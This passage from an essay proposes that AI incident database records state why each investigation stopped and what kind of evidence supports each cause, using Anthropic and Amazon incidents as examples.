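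| Why it stopped | Anthropic wanted to disclose the incident quickly | Anthropic found no single origin in training, and did not publish who had assumed what about the internet connection |

A reader of the first version would know that the diagnosis was early and why. One who returned in September would see what Anthropic had learned and what was still missing. The whole record is a little longer than some descriptions already in the AIID.

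Editors could choose the reason for stopping from a short list: the investigator had found something to fix, judged earlier causes too remote, ran out of evidence, ran out of time, lacked access, or gave no reason. The last option would probably be the most common at first, since investigators usually don't state their stop rule. Most incidents will have no published investigation. An editor could record that in a few seconds, and it would be more informative than a blank.

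Incident records should also label the evidence for each cause. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy already separates known causes from potential ones, but the AIID could add whether an investigator tested the factor, a party to the incident asserted it, or somebody inferred it from press reports. Amazon's explanation of "user error" would then appear as the company's assertion, next to the account from the Financial Times's sources, and the editor would not have to decide which was right.

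Editors might not want to read hundred-page investigations, so the investigating organisation could supply the three answers. Official forms could include the same fields, and a database could copy any answers that became public. A company might misuse the fields by writing "ran out of evidence" when it had decided not to look. That would be a specific public statement, which an outside investigator could check if they later gained access to the records.
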